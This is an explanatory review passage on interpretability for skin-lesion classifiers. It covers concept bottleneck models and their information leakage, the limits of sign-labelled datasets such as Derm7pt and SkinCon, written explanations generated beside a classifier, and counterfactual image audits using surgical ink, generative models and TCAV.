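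A simple classifier built on the features reached an AUC of 0.939, compared with 0.947 for one built directly on the embedding, so using the readable features lost very little performance. It is less clear how far it beat classifiers built from signs that people had named in advance, because Yan and colleagues report 0.765 both as the score of that baseline using MONET, a skin-image model, and as the score of a sparse autoencoder on MONET. On CLIP and MONET, the discovered features did worse than the named signs by about 0.05 each. The quality of the features seems to depend heavily on the underlying model.

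Besides naming features, Yan and colleagues tested what happened when they switched some off. They built trap sets of ISIC images for hair, rulers and pen marks, reversing each artefact's link with the diagnosis at test time, as Bissoto and colleagues had. Switching off the five features that responded most to each artefact raised the AUC by 12% to 38%. This is decent evidence that those features carried the artefact, though switching off five unrelated features would be a useful control. It doesn't show that they carried only the artefact. Testing that would require switching them off on images without the artefact, where the classifier can use only the lesion's own signs.

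## Building the diagnosis from named clinical signs

When a model discovers its own factors, someone has to work out afterwards what each one means. Developers can instead choose the meanings first, by training a network to predict signs that dermatologists already name, such as a blue-whitish veil, and then computing the diagnosis from those predictions. This design is called a concept bottleneck model because all the information used for the diagnosis has to pass through a short list of signs.

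### From image to signs to diagnosis

Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a strict version for dermoscopy. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network that has already learned from ordinary photographs turns the dermoscopic image into a list of numbers.
2. Seven small classifiers, one for each sign on the dermoscopic 7-point checklist, read that list. The one for streaks chooses between absent, regular and irregular.
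3. The program keeps the top-scoring option for each sign and discards the scores.
4. A much smaller network receives only these seven answers and returns the diagnosis.

Training needs images labeled for both the signs and the diagnosis. Nápoles and colleagues do not use errors in the diagnosis to adjust the first two steps, so the sign detectors learn only from the sign labels.

A doctor can correct a sign and get a new diagnosis. Suppose step 4 is a simple formula over four yes-or-no signs, with made-up weights:

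P(melanoma) = σ(−3 + 1.6 × atypical network + 2.0 × veil + 1.4 × irregular streaks + 0.8 × irregular dots)

For one lesion, the model predicts an atypical network, a veil and irregular dots, but no streaks. The sum is 1.4, which gives a melanoma probability of about 0.80. A dermatologist decides from the photograph that the bluish patch is surgical ink and changes the veil from 1 to 0. The sum drops to −0.6 and the probability to about 0.35. The lesion is no longer flagged at a threshold of 0.5, though a more cautious clinic using 0.3 would still flag it. If the veil was real, her correction could cause a melanoma to be missed at the 0.5 threshold.

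Two experiments simulated such corrections by replacing predicted signs with the labels in the dataset. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis*, report that correct signs raised their model's accuracy by up to 7.1% and that deliberately wrong ones lowered it. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025), in *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, found that replacing every predicted sign with its label raised balanced accuracy on all three of their dermoscopy datasets. But a real doctor would not always agree with the dataset's labels.

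Improving on the uncorrected model is also a weak test. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) proposes subtracting an ordinary classifier's accuracy from the bottleneck's accuracy after correction. If the result is negative, the doctor has spent time checking signs and made less accurate diagnoses than the ordinary classifier would have.

### The labelled images

Few skin datasets have labels for signs, because an expert has to judge every sign in every image. Three are in common use.

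| Dataset | Images | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 1,011 cases, 252 of them melanomas, each with a dermoscopic and a clinical photograph | The seven checklist signs |
| PH2 | 200 dermoscopic images: 80 common nevi, 80 atypical nevi, 40 melanomas | Dermoscopic signs, five of them shared with Derm7pt |
| SkinCon | 3,230 clinical photographs of many skin diseases | 48 general signs, such as plaque, scale and erosion |

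Many Derm7pt experiments, including the one in *MICA* (2024), use only the 827 nevi and melanomas. This makes the task easier because it excludes other lesions that can resemble melanoma. Skirzyński and colleagues consider the signs in all three datasets subjective and the SkinCon labels also noisy.

The label noise in SkinCon is partly systematic. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, and *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) found that SkinCon's redness labels vary with skin tone. A model trained on these labels learned the pattern, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for redness on dark skin. Three methods for finding wrong labels missed the images where redness was probably left unlabeled, possibly because they relied on the model that had learned this pattern.

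Image-text models are a cheaper source of labels. They have one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. To label a lesion, the program compares the picture's list with the list for a phrase such as "blue-whitish veil" and counts the sign as present if the similarity is above a threshold. MONET, which learned from images and text in the medical literature, works this way. According to Hugging Face's *MONET (Medical cONcept rETriever)* page, dermatologists checked its labels, and it is competitive with models trained on hand-labelled clinical photographs. Performance depends heavily on the training material. When Patrício and colleagues used general image-text models to find signs in dermoscopic images, their system classified most lesions as nevi, while MONET and a model tuned on dermoscopy did much better.

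Some developers also use software to choose the signs, with odd results. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows sample explanations from several methods for an ISIC image. One method's leading reason for predicting melanoma was "magnesium". Another's was "cancer", which explains little because it nearly restates the diagnosis.

### Accuracy, and errors in the signs

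Few studies cleanly compare concept bottlenecks with unrestricted classifiers on dermoscopy images. In *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2023), a bottleneck trained on all of HAM10000 scored 81.0, and a simple classifier with direct access to the image features scored 82.5. With only a few labelled images per diagnosis, neither model was consistently better.

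Recent papers mostly compare bottlenecks with one another. Wu and colleagues' model, UniCon, reached an AUC of 0.903 on Derm7pt, compared with 0.885 for a plain bottleneck. The test set had only 101 images and scores varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between runs, so the difference could be noise. Their closest comparison to an unrestricted model was PanDerm, a large skin-image model, but they ran it without its own pretrained weights. Patrício and colleagues improved on a standard bottleneck's balanced accuracy by 8 points on PH2, 5 on HAM10000 and 1.5 on Derm7pt. These gains don't show how a strong ordinary classifier would have scored on the same images.

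The predicted signs are often wrong. Of the 19 networks that Nápoles and colleagues tried, the best predicted 70% of the signs correctly, or about two mistakes in every seven-sign description. One of these networks still got 90% of diagnoses right, on a version of Derm7pt from which the researchers had removed the ambiguous images. A network can therefore diagnose well while describing lesions poorly, and a doctor who checks the signs would find something to correct for most lesions.

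This problem is worse on images from another hospital. When Wu and colleagues tested on 120 images from PH2, which was not used for training, the plain bottleneck's AUC fell to 0.728 and UniCon's to 0.786. The AUC for the signs fell by a similar amount, from 0.861 to 0.725 for the plain bottleneck and from 0.910 to 0.779 for UniCon. Rahman and colleagues' detectors, also trained on Derm7pt, reached AUCs on PH2 of 0.84 to 0.92 for streaks, regression and the veil, and 0.70 for irregular dots and globules. An atypical pigment network is one of the checklist's major signs, but their AUC for telling it from a typical one was 0.58, not far above guessing.

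### When a sign carries more than its name

Most bottleneck models pass probabilities to the last step, not yes-or-no answers, and a probability has room for extra information. Suppose a set of nevi and melanomas all have irregular streaks. The true sign cannot separate them. But if training also rewards a correct diagnosis, the streak detector may learn to output 0.95 for the melanomas and 0.75 for the nevi. With another invented formula,

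P(melanoma) = σ(20 × (streaks − 0.85))

the melanomas get 0.88 and the nevi get 0.12. The diagnosis is right, and the explanation ("irregular streaks") is the same for both groups. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it formally: a sign leaks when its predicted value has more mutual information with the diagnosis than its true value does. A sign can also leak information about other signs, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out, so that the "streaks" value partly encodes the veil.

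Leakage makes the correction step unreliable. Suppose a doctor agrees that one of the nevi has streaks and sets the value for streaks to 1. The probability of melanoma rises from 0.12 to 0.95, although she only confirmed what the model had predicted.

High accuracy does not reveal the problem, and may even come from it. Researchers have several tests:

- **Reveal the true signs.** *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares accuracy with the model's own signs and accuracy with all the true ones. If the diagnosis depends on what the signs mean, true signs should do at least as well. A drop points to leakage.
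- **Shuffle the signs.** The same paper checks that accuracy falls to chance once shuffling has removed their meaning. On everyday photographs, its own model passed both tests and a popular method that builds its list of signs automatically leaked strongly.
- **Start with the useless signs.** *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) ranks the signs from least to most correlated with the diagnosis. It then trains one simple classifier on the true values and another on the predicted values, adding signs in that order. If the predicted values do better, they carry something extra.

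The usual remedy is to round every sign to a definite answer, as Nápoles and colleagues do, and keep the diagnosis from influencing the sign detectors. Rounding removes the easy route for leakage, in which the last step uses small differences in a probability. But a detector that reports a veil on every dark lesion, whether or not there is one, still passes on information about darkness labeled as a veil, even in a yes-or-no answer. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* therefore goes slightly too far by defining such a model as unable to leak.

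Rounding each sign to present or absent also discards uncertainty. A veil with a probability of 0.51 and one with 0.99 both become "present", and Nápoles and colleagues acknowledge that models that use probabilities score higher. *In Defense of Information Leakage* warns that a strict bottleneck can reduce accuracy a lot. More elaborate designs, which describe each sign with a list of numbers, recover some of that accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that they tend to leak more information and may be less interpretable than the plain version.

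The diagnosis can also draw on information other than the named signs. Patrício and colleagues give a language model a list of yes-or-no signs and ask for the diagnosis. To improve the answers, they include the signs and diagnoses of the training images that look most like the new one. On PH2, a single example raised balanced accuracy to 83.6% with one language model and 85.1% with another. The program picks the examples by comparing image features, so a melanoma among them gives the language model evidence about the new lesion that doesn't come from its listed signs.

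### How much diagnosis the signs can carry

Even when every sign is identified correctly, a model that uses only the signs has to give the same diagnosis to a melanoma and a nevus with identical signs, so one diagnosis will be wrong. Nápoles and colleagues found 305 different seven-sign profiles among the 1,011 cases in Derm7pt, and 50 of those profiles included both melanomas and other lesions. These mixed profiles cover 306 cases (30.3% of the dataset), including 136 of the 252 melanomas (54%).

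The most accurate rule based on these profiles assigns each profile its most common diagnosis. It correctly classifies all 705 cases in profiles where every case has the same diagnosis, and 226 of the other 306, for a total of 931 out of 1,011 (92.1%). Classifying every case as not melanoma would be 75.1% accurate.

This ceiling is too generous in one respect, because the rule uses the known diagnoses to make its choice and profiles have only 3.3 cases on average. A profile with one case counts as perfectly predictable, though the next patient with the same signs might have a different diagnosis. Nápoles and colleagues also used detailed signs, with eight options for blood vessels alone. Seven yes-or-no signs allow at most 128 profiles, so a simplified model would put more lesions into the same profile.

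The ceiling may be too low in another respect, because some of the overlap comes from bad labels. In one mixed profile, a melanoma and a seborrheic keratosis (a harmless warty growth) are both labeled with looped "hairpin" vessels and no other sign. Nápoles and colleagues saw irregular pigmentation and irregular vessels in the melanoma's photograph that the labels leave out, though they want dermatologists to confirm this. They also say that any bottleneck scoring above 92.1% on Derm7pt must be leaking. This holds if the model has the true signs. But if it uses predicted signs, two lesions with identical true signs can receive different predictions, so a score slightly above the limit is suspicious but doesn't prove leakage.

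Nápoles and colleagues dealt with the mixed profiles by deleting cases, which makes the results look better than they are. Removing all the mixed profiles leaves 705 cases, only 116 of them melanomas. A program that never reported melanoma would be right on 84% of these, which makes the best network's 90% less impressive. A second version keeps the melanomas from the mixed profiles and deletes only the benign cases that share those profiles. The paper gives the maximum possible accuracy for this version as 83.2%, but that is just the share of cases that remain (841 of 1,011). With those benign cases gone, no profile is mixed and the true maximum is 100%, which is why one network could score 85%.

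A mixed profile can still be useful to a doctor. In Derm7pt, 74% of lesions with both an atypical network and irregular streaks are melanomas, which is a good reason for a biopsy but does not confirm the diagnosis. A model that reported this 74% would represent the evidence more accurately than one that reported only "melanoma".

General skin signs provide less diagnostic information. Huang, Li and Lin (2026) found in *DermKG* that SkinCon's 3,230 images have only 813 distinct combinations of its 48 signs. One combination, a red plaque, accounts for 11% of the images. The best possible rule based on these signs would identify the right disease out of 113 in 38.9% of cases and the right broad category out of nine in 77.6%. Always choosing the most common category would be right in 65.1%. Using the experts' sign labels, logistic regression found a third of the melanomas. A neural network that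 compared each lesion with a learned profile of every disease, then combined the scores within each category, found 48%. Huang and colleagues attribute most of its overall improvement to training it in that way.

In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) measured on a larger scale how much performance is lost when a classifier has only the clinical signs. Their dataset, SkinLex, combines four sources into 20,411 records labelled with the same 48 signs. A classifier given only these signs reached an average AUC of 0.856 when sorting the records into nine categories. The same type of classifier reached 0.891 with features from a general-purpose image model.

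Little of this transfers to melanoma on dermoscopy. Only 465 of the records (2.3%) are melanomas, while 74% are inflammatory conditions such as rashes. Most of the images are clinical photographs, and the list of signs has no pigment network, streaks or blue-whitish veil. The gap of 0.035 is probably smaller than it would be in a working system, because people had described the signs, so there were no detection errors, and a network trained on skin would presumably beat the general-purpose one. On the other hand, a language model extracted many of the signs from captions, and unmentioned signs counted as absent, which makes the signs look less informative than they are. The method does carry over. One classifier gets the experts' signs, another gets the images, and the two are compared before a bottleneck is built. Derm7pt has the labels for this.

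### Explanations written beside a classifier

Other developers leave the classifier unrestricted and add an explanation in clinical language. Ilyosbekov (2025), in *MelanomaNet*, trained an ordinary network on the ISIC 2019 images. The network reached 85.6% accuracy but found only 74.5% of melanomas. A separate program outlines the lesion and scores its asymmetry, border, colours and diameter, but the classifier does not use these scores.

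The paper's two example reports show the weakness of this arrangement. The network correctly classified one lesion as a nevus with 94% confidence and the other as a melanoma with 100% confidence. By the program's own thresholds, however, both lesions have acceptable asymmetry, regular borders, too many colours and too large a diameter, so both count as medium risk. These four findings therefore cannot explain how the network told the lesions apart. The program also measures diameter in pixels, not millimetres. Ilyosbekov concedes that the explanations cannot guarantee that the network follows clinical logic.

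Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation*, link the explanation more closely to the classifier. Their program measures asymmetry, border and colour from an outline of the lesion. They then train an extra layer on top of an image network so that each lesion's image features resemble its measurements, and the diagnosis comes from that layer. They report an accuracy of 92.8% and an AUC of 0.961, compared with 94.3% and 0.972 for the plain network, which made about ten fewer errors on the 714 test images.

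The program produces the written report by a different method, giving the measurements to DeepSeek, a language model, along with phrases that a general image-text model matched to the picture. One sample report lists ulceration and "satellite lesions", small deposits of tumour near the main one, as signs of advanced disease. A doctor should check such phrases against the image, because general image-text models were poor at finding dermoscopic signs in Patrício and colleagues' tests. The border measurement is also doubtful. It is the average curvature of the outline, and the inward and outward bends of any closed outline cancel to leave one full turn, however jagged the edge is. A ragged border would therefore score lower than a smooth one of the same size, because its outline is longer, unless the program ignores the direction of each bend, which the published formula does not mention.

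Three dermatologists rated the system highly, giving it 4.6 out of 5 for interpretability. Their ratings show that the reports read well and fit clinical habits, but a doctor cannot tell from a report whether the classifier used the clinical signs described there.

Newer models write the description, the reasoning and the diagnosis themselves. *DermoGPT* (2026) tests whether the three agree. Disagreement is a clear warning, but they could also agree because the model reached the diagnosis from the pixels and then wrote a description to match. A better test is to change the description and see whether the diagnosis changes too. When Patrício and colleagues' system runs without the added examples, its language model receives only the list of signs, so deleting "blue-whitish veil" can change the diagnosis. In Zheng and colleagues' system, changing the asymmetry score would change the report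 but not the diagnosis.

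## Auditing a classifier by altering the images

Researchers can find out what affects a classifier's score by changing one feature of a photograph, keeping the rest the same and running the classifier again. They call the altered copy a counterfactual image. The method works on any trained classifier, including one with no interpretable factors. Some changes need only a pen or a few lines of code, but others, such as adding a pigment network, need a generative model, which makes mistakes.

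### Ink on the skin

The simplest way to alter the images is to alter the skin itself. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), researchers photographed 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, marked the skin with a violet surgical pen and photographed the lesions again. They also cropped the ink out of the marked photographs. The classifier was a neural network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

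| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Nevi flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The 41 extra false alarms account for the drop in specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. Each lesion served as its own comparison, so differences between patients can't explain the drop.

The AUC fell much less than the specificity. Ink raised the scores of both nevi and melanomas, so their ranking mostly held but many nevi crossed the threshold. A developer who checked only the AUC could easily have missed the problem.

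Cropping the marked photographs left 3 false alarms, fewer than the 17 on the unmarked photographs. Besides the ink, cropping removed everything else around the lesion and probably made the lesion larger in the frame. One of these changes presumably helped, but the experiment can't show which.

### The limits of saliency maps

The same researchers used saliency maps to trace the false alarms to the ink. These heat maps colour each part of a photograph according to its influence on the score. Some methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, while others blank out one patch at a time and rerun the classifier.

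Saliency maps work for ink because ink has its own place in the picture, but most dermoscopic signs don't. Dark pigment, several colours and an atypical network can all occupy the same pixels, so a bright patch over the lesion doesn't reveal which of them mattered. Saliency maps can't isolate a pink tint either, because it covers the whole photograph. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), and argue that saliency maps would probably have missed most of the features they found.

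Some saliency maps are also unreliable evidence of how the classifier works. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which certain maps stayed the same after researchers randomised the network's weights, and another in which common explanation methods did not reliably reveal a shortcut that researchers had planted.

### Editing a lesion with ten factors

*Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used latent factors to explain a classifier that sorts ISIC lesions into seven diagnoses. The classifier was an ordinary network, and a separate VAE supplied the ten factors described earlier, such as size and roundness.

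For each lesion, their program searches for a small change in the factors that alters the diagnosis. It minimises

γ · (features reduced) + β · (features present) − c · min(margin, κ) + η · ‖x₀ − x‖² + ν · ‖z₀ − z‖²

where x₀ and z₀ are the original image and its latent code, and x and z are the altered versions. The margin is the amount by which the best other diagnosis beats the original one, and κ caps the reward for increasing it. The first term is there because Luss and colleagues define an explanation as something added to the image, so reducing a feature incurs a penalty. The second keeps the list of features short, and the last two keep the new lesion close to the old one.

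In one example, making a melanoma rounder changed the classifier's answer to nevus. In another, darkening a benign keratosis (a harmless growth) changed the answer to melanoma. Both results agree with what dermatologists look for. But making a nevus rounder and smaller changed the answer to vascular lesion, which dermatologists recognise mainly by its red or purple colour. Either the classifier had learned something odd about size, or the edit changed more than roundness and size, and the explanation looks the same in both cases.

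The ten factors also limit what the method can find. None of them represents hair, ink or lighting, so the method would explain a classifier that relied on ink in terms of shape and darkness. Luss and colleagues tested how useful 200 online participants found the explanations, but they used celebrity faces rather than lesions.

They also compared their method with Grad-CAM, a popular technique for making saliency maps. When they kept only the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted, the ISIC classifier gave its original diagnosis half the time.

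### Five classifiers and two dermatologists

DeGrave and colleagues did not start from a list of features. They let a generative model change whatever moved the score and asked dermatologists to describe the result. They audited these classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, trained on both dermoscopic and ordinary clinical photographs;
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier trained only on clinical photographs;
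- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two phone apps whose networks the researchers extracted from the Android installation files;
- a smaller version of the winner of ISIC's 2020 challenge, with three networks instead of 90.

The developers of several other systems declined to share their networks.

For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative adversarial network. Its generator alters a photograph to match a target score, and its discriminator learns to tell altered photographs from real ones. Training rewards the generator for producing images that the discriminator classifies as real and that the classifier scores close to the target. It also rewards the generator for restoring the original photograph when given the altered image and the original score.

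DeGrave and colleagues modified an earlier method in which the discriminator compares an altered image with real images that have the target score. If high-scoring photographs often include a ruler, that comparison pushes the generator to draw rulers, even if the classifier ignores them. They removed this pressure by comparing the altered images with real photographs of any score.

They trained ten generators, two for each of the five classifiers, with one trained on ISIC images and the other on clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick-17k. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics card. From every photograph, a generator then made one copy that its classifier scored as benign and another that it scored as malignant. After removing images with visible artefacts, they kept 100 ISIC photographs and 92 clinical ones, which gave 960 pairs of copies across the five classifiers.

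Two dermatologists read the pairs in random order without knowing which copy had the higher score. They first chose the copy that looked more like a melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After the first 100 pairs, the researchers turned these descriptions into a list, which the dermatologists could still add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so reading all 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

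The researchers assigned a direction to a feature if it was stronger in one kind of copy at least twice as often as in the other. The main results were these:

| Feature | How it went with the melanoma score |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Higher, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually higher |
| Atypical pigment network | Higher for DeepDerm and both apps, on dermoscopic images |
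| Blue-white veil | Higher, most clearly for the ISIC challenge model |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually lower on dermoscopic images, sometimes higher on clinical ones |
| Grooves or a net-like texture in the surrounding skin | Lower for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
| Pink tint | Lower for DeepDerm, higher for Scanoma |
| Darker surrounding skin | Higher on clinical photographs |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs for all but ModelDerm, which had never been trained on dermoscopic images. This pattern is reassuring because dermatologists also treat dark pigment as suspicious.

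Features outside the lesion are harder to judge. Hair suggests where on the body a lesion is, and skin texture may reflect the patient's age or sun exposure, so both could be somewhat useful for diagnosis. A pink tint most likely comes from the lighting or the camera. Two classifiers responded to it in opposite directions, which makes a medical explanation even less plausible.

The audit also explained some individual errors. Scanoma flagged one harmless lesion because of its dark pigment and atypical network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. It flagged another partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like texture, which is not a reason a dermatologist would give.

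### Checking the pink tint

The researchers could test the effect of tint without a generator because simple arithmetic can change a photograph's colour. They took 20,260 ISIC images of melanomas and look-alikes, shifted the colour of each in a range of directions and recorded how the scores changed. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested.

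The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. At a threshold of 0.5, a drop of that size would change a lesion's classification from malignant to benign if it had scored 0.6, but not if it had scored 0.9.

This is good evidence about the tint, but the other findings still depend on the generators. The researchers tried a similar test for brightness to learn whether the effect of darker surrounding skin came from skin tone or lighting, but the results varied with how they changed the brightness. In 2023, they presented the finding as insight into why classifiers do worse on dark skin. But in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) says the explanation remains unclear and could involve skin tone, lighting or both.

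DeGrave lists other limits. Generators of this type rarely make large changes in shape, so the audit could miss a classifier's dependence on lesion size. The audit also reveals little about rare features such as sutures. The two dermatologists usually agreed on a feature's direction but not on how often it appeared, so the frequencies are only a rough guide to importance.

### One black box explaining another

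Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, 2026) object to using generators at all, because an altered image may reflect the generator's tendencies as much as the classifier's behaviour, and it is hard to tell which.

Their own method, which uses no generator, starts from a lesion classified as benign and finds the most similar lesion classified as malignant. It then identifies a minimal set of pixels sufficient to produce the malignant result. Finally, it shifts the pixels in one region of the benign lesion towards those pixels' values until the classification changes.

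They compared this method with a generative adversarial network and a diffusion model on 277 ISIC lesions that a classifier had labeled benign. Their method changed the classification of 67% of the lesions while keeping the images fairly close to the originals. The generative methods succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed, but some of their images showed a completely different lesion. The adversarial network's outputs closely resembled one another.

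That failure shows what can go wrong, but it is weak evidence against DeGrave and colleagues' results, because Kelly and colleagues used a different adversarial network, with its default settings, on only 1,250 images. Kelly and colleagues' own edits shift patches of pixels, which may change the score without resembling any sign that a dermatologist could name. Such an edit shows that changing that spot easily changes the classifier's score, but not which clinical feature matters. They consider realism unnecessary for an audit, and they have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

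A better answer to the objection is to run the audit on classifiers whose behaviour is already known. Rahman and colleagues did this for the clinical signs of dermoscopy, and they know of no earlier study that did so.

### A generator with seven knobs

They built a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Their model also takes seven numbers between 0 and 1, which they call knobs, one for each sign on the 7-point checklist. They trained it on images of 584 melanomas and 8,760 benign lesions from ISIC 2020, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels.

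The ISIC 2020 images have no labels for clinical signs, so the labels came from a concept bottleneck model. A second model, trained separately on the experts' labels in Derm7pt, was used to check whether adjusting each latent factor had the intended effect.

To test a classifier, the researchers take the seven values estimated for a real lesion and generate two images, one with a chosen value set to 0 and the other with it set to 1, keeping the noise and the other six values the same. They then measure the change in the classifier's logit, the number that the function σ turns into a probability. Adding 1 to the logit multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 2.7.

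The generator first needed a colour correction. Between 78.5% and 84.8% of its test images fell outside the colour range that covers 99% of real photographs. The researchers traced this to the average colour of the starting noise and adjusted it, which cut the share to between 6.6% and 13.3%. Without the correction, auditors could have mistaken a classifier's response to strange colours for a response to a clinical sign.

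The knobs only partly separated the signs. Rahman and colleagues called a knob successful if it raised the reading for its own sign more than any other knob did. The knobs for pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation (blotches) and regression passed, but those for the blue-white veil, streaks, and dots and globules failed.

A knob could pass even if it changed other signs more than its own. Turning up pigmentation raised the pigmentation reading by 3.2 standard deviations, but it also raised the veil reading by 7.2 and the streak reading by 3.2. It still passed because no other knob raised pigmentation more. A classifier that relied only on the veil could therefore appear to depend on pigmentation. Only 13 of the 584 melanomas in the training data had an estimated veil value of at least 0.5, so the generator had few examples to learn the veil as a separate sign.

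### The control that failed

Before running the audit, Rahman and colleagues wrote into their code a rule for judging it. They trained one classifier to recognise pigmentation and another to recognise a blue-white veil. For each, the matching knob had to produce the largest significant rise in the classifier's output from at least three of four sets of starting values. They also trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels, which should hardly have responded.

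The pigmentation classifier passed with all four sets of starting values, but the veil classifier failed with all four, so the audit was invalid by its own rule. The researchers traced the failure to the training labels. They had trained the veil classifier to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil values from the quarter with the lowest, but almost every image had a value near zero, and only 41 of 33,126 reached 0.5. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels.

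The classifier had therefore learned mostly other things. The vessel and pigmentation knobs each raised its logit by 4.9, and the veil knob raised it by 1.2. The intended answer for this classifier was wrong, and the audit may have been right.

For the next attempt, the researchers paired each image that had a high value for the target sign with one that had a low value, choosing pairs that were similar on the other six signs and had the same melanoma label. The pairs differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations on the target sign and by at most 0.158 on any other. The audit found the right sign in all 16 controls, which consisted of four classifiers for each of the four signs whose knobs worked.

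The same model labeled both these controls and the generator's training data, so a shared error could have made the two sets of labels agree. The researchers therefore built another set of controls using the second model's labels. The audit found the right sign in all 12 controls, which covered pigment network, vessels and pigmentation. There were too few matched pairs to test regression.

The four classifiers for each sign were trained on the same pairs, so the totals of 16 and 12 successes count as closer to four and three. Both labelling models were also trained on Derm7pt and may share its mistakes. The audit was never tested with matched controls for the three signs whose knobs had failed.

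### Concept activation vectors

The researchers gave the same 16 controls to an older method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which needs no altered images. It looks for a direction inside the classifier that corresponds to a sign:

1. Collect images that have the sign and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the numbers in one of its internal layers.
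3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of numbers. Its weights give the direction v, the concept activation vector.
4. For each test image, calculate g · v, where g records how the melanoma logit responds to small changes in each number in the layer. A positive result means that a small step towards the sign raises the logit.
5. Report the share of images with a positive result, and compare it with the shares for random directions.

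TCAV recovered the target in 11 of the 16 controls. It failed on all four controls built on a vision transformer, a different network design from the other twelve, and on one of those twelve. A version of TCAV in a public software library, run with its default settings, recovered the target in none of the three controls it was tested on.

Part of the problem is that g is the same for every image in the last layers of two of the network designs, so the score can only be 0 or 1. For example, if g = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then g · v = 0.4 for every image and the score is 1. Turning v by about 20 degrees to (0.28, 0.96) makes g · v = −0.4 and the score 0. A modest change in the example images could therefore move the score from one extreme to the other. Rahman and colleagues accordingly limit their criticism to the versions and layers they tested.

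TCAV also failed to flag the flawed veil control. The images that defined its veil direction were selected using the same poor labels that had trained the control, which is why the two agreed. DeGrave avoided TCAV because of doubts about its validity, including whether a single direction represents each sign well.

### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

The classifier trained on shuffled labels had seemed to behave properly. Its largest response to any knob was 0.091 logits, compared with a median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers, a ratio of 0.023. But its scores also hardly varied on real photographs. When the researchers divided each classifier's response by the spread of its own logits, the ratio rose to 0.47, well above the original rule's limit of 0.25.

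The researchers trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels, for a total of 18 that had learned nothing real about melanoma. Eleven responded more to pigmentation than to any other factor compared, presumably because darkening a lesion changes the image so much. The usual significance test found a positive effect in 13% of the cases checked. The rule for recognising controls would have accepted four of the 18 classifiers as pigmentation detectors.

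Rahman and colleagues got better results with a stricter measure, which subtracts the largest response to any other knob from the response to the target knob and divides the difference by the spread of the classifier's logits. By this measure, all eight pigment-network controls, all eight vessel controls and seven of the eight pigmentation controls scored above every classifier trained on shuffled labels. The regression controls scored about zero, so their four passes in the first test are weak evidence.

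### What moved the melanoma classifiers

Increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, by 3.12 on average, which multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma more than 20-fold. It also raised the logit in all six classifiers trained on HAM10000. Six of the ISIC classifiers had a mean response of 1.01 relative to the spread of their logits, compared with 0.23 for the classifiers trained on shuffled labels. DeGrave and colleagues also found that darker pigment raised the score, using different generators and classifiers, so this result seems fairly solid.

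The cause of the classifiers' response is less clear. The knob changed the veil more than the pigmentation, so the researchers estimated how much each change contributed. The veil accounted for 3% to 18% of the effect. In 31 of 128 generated sequences, pigmentation rose more than any other sign, and the logit still went up by about 2. The veil therefore probably isn't the main cause. But all the measured changes together explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the logit, and something unmeasured could account for much of the rest.

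Side effects can also hide a classifier's dependence on a sign. When the researchers related the classifiers' logits to the signs in real photographs, blood vessels were the strongest sign for all six main ISIC classifiers. Yet turning up the vessel knob raised the logit by only 0.29 on average, partly because the knob also lowered the readings for other signs, including the pigment network.

The comparison with real photographs is no more reliable, even though it identified the target in all 28 matched controls. Matching made the target sign nearly independent of the others, which is the easiest case for such a method. In the melanoma data the signs occur together, so the comparison can attribute one sign's effect to another.

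### A procedure for an audit

Together, the two studies suggest that an audit should have dermatologists read the images and should include controls with known answers. DeGrave and colleagues did only the first, and Rahman and colleagues did only the second.

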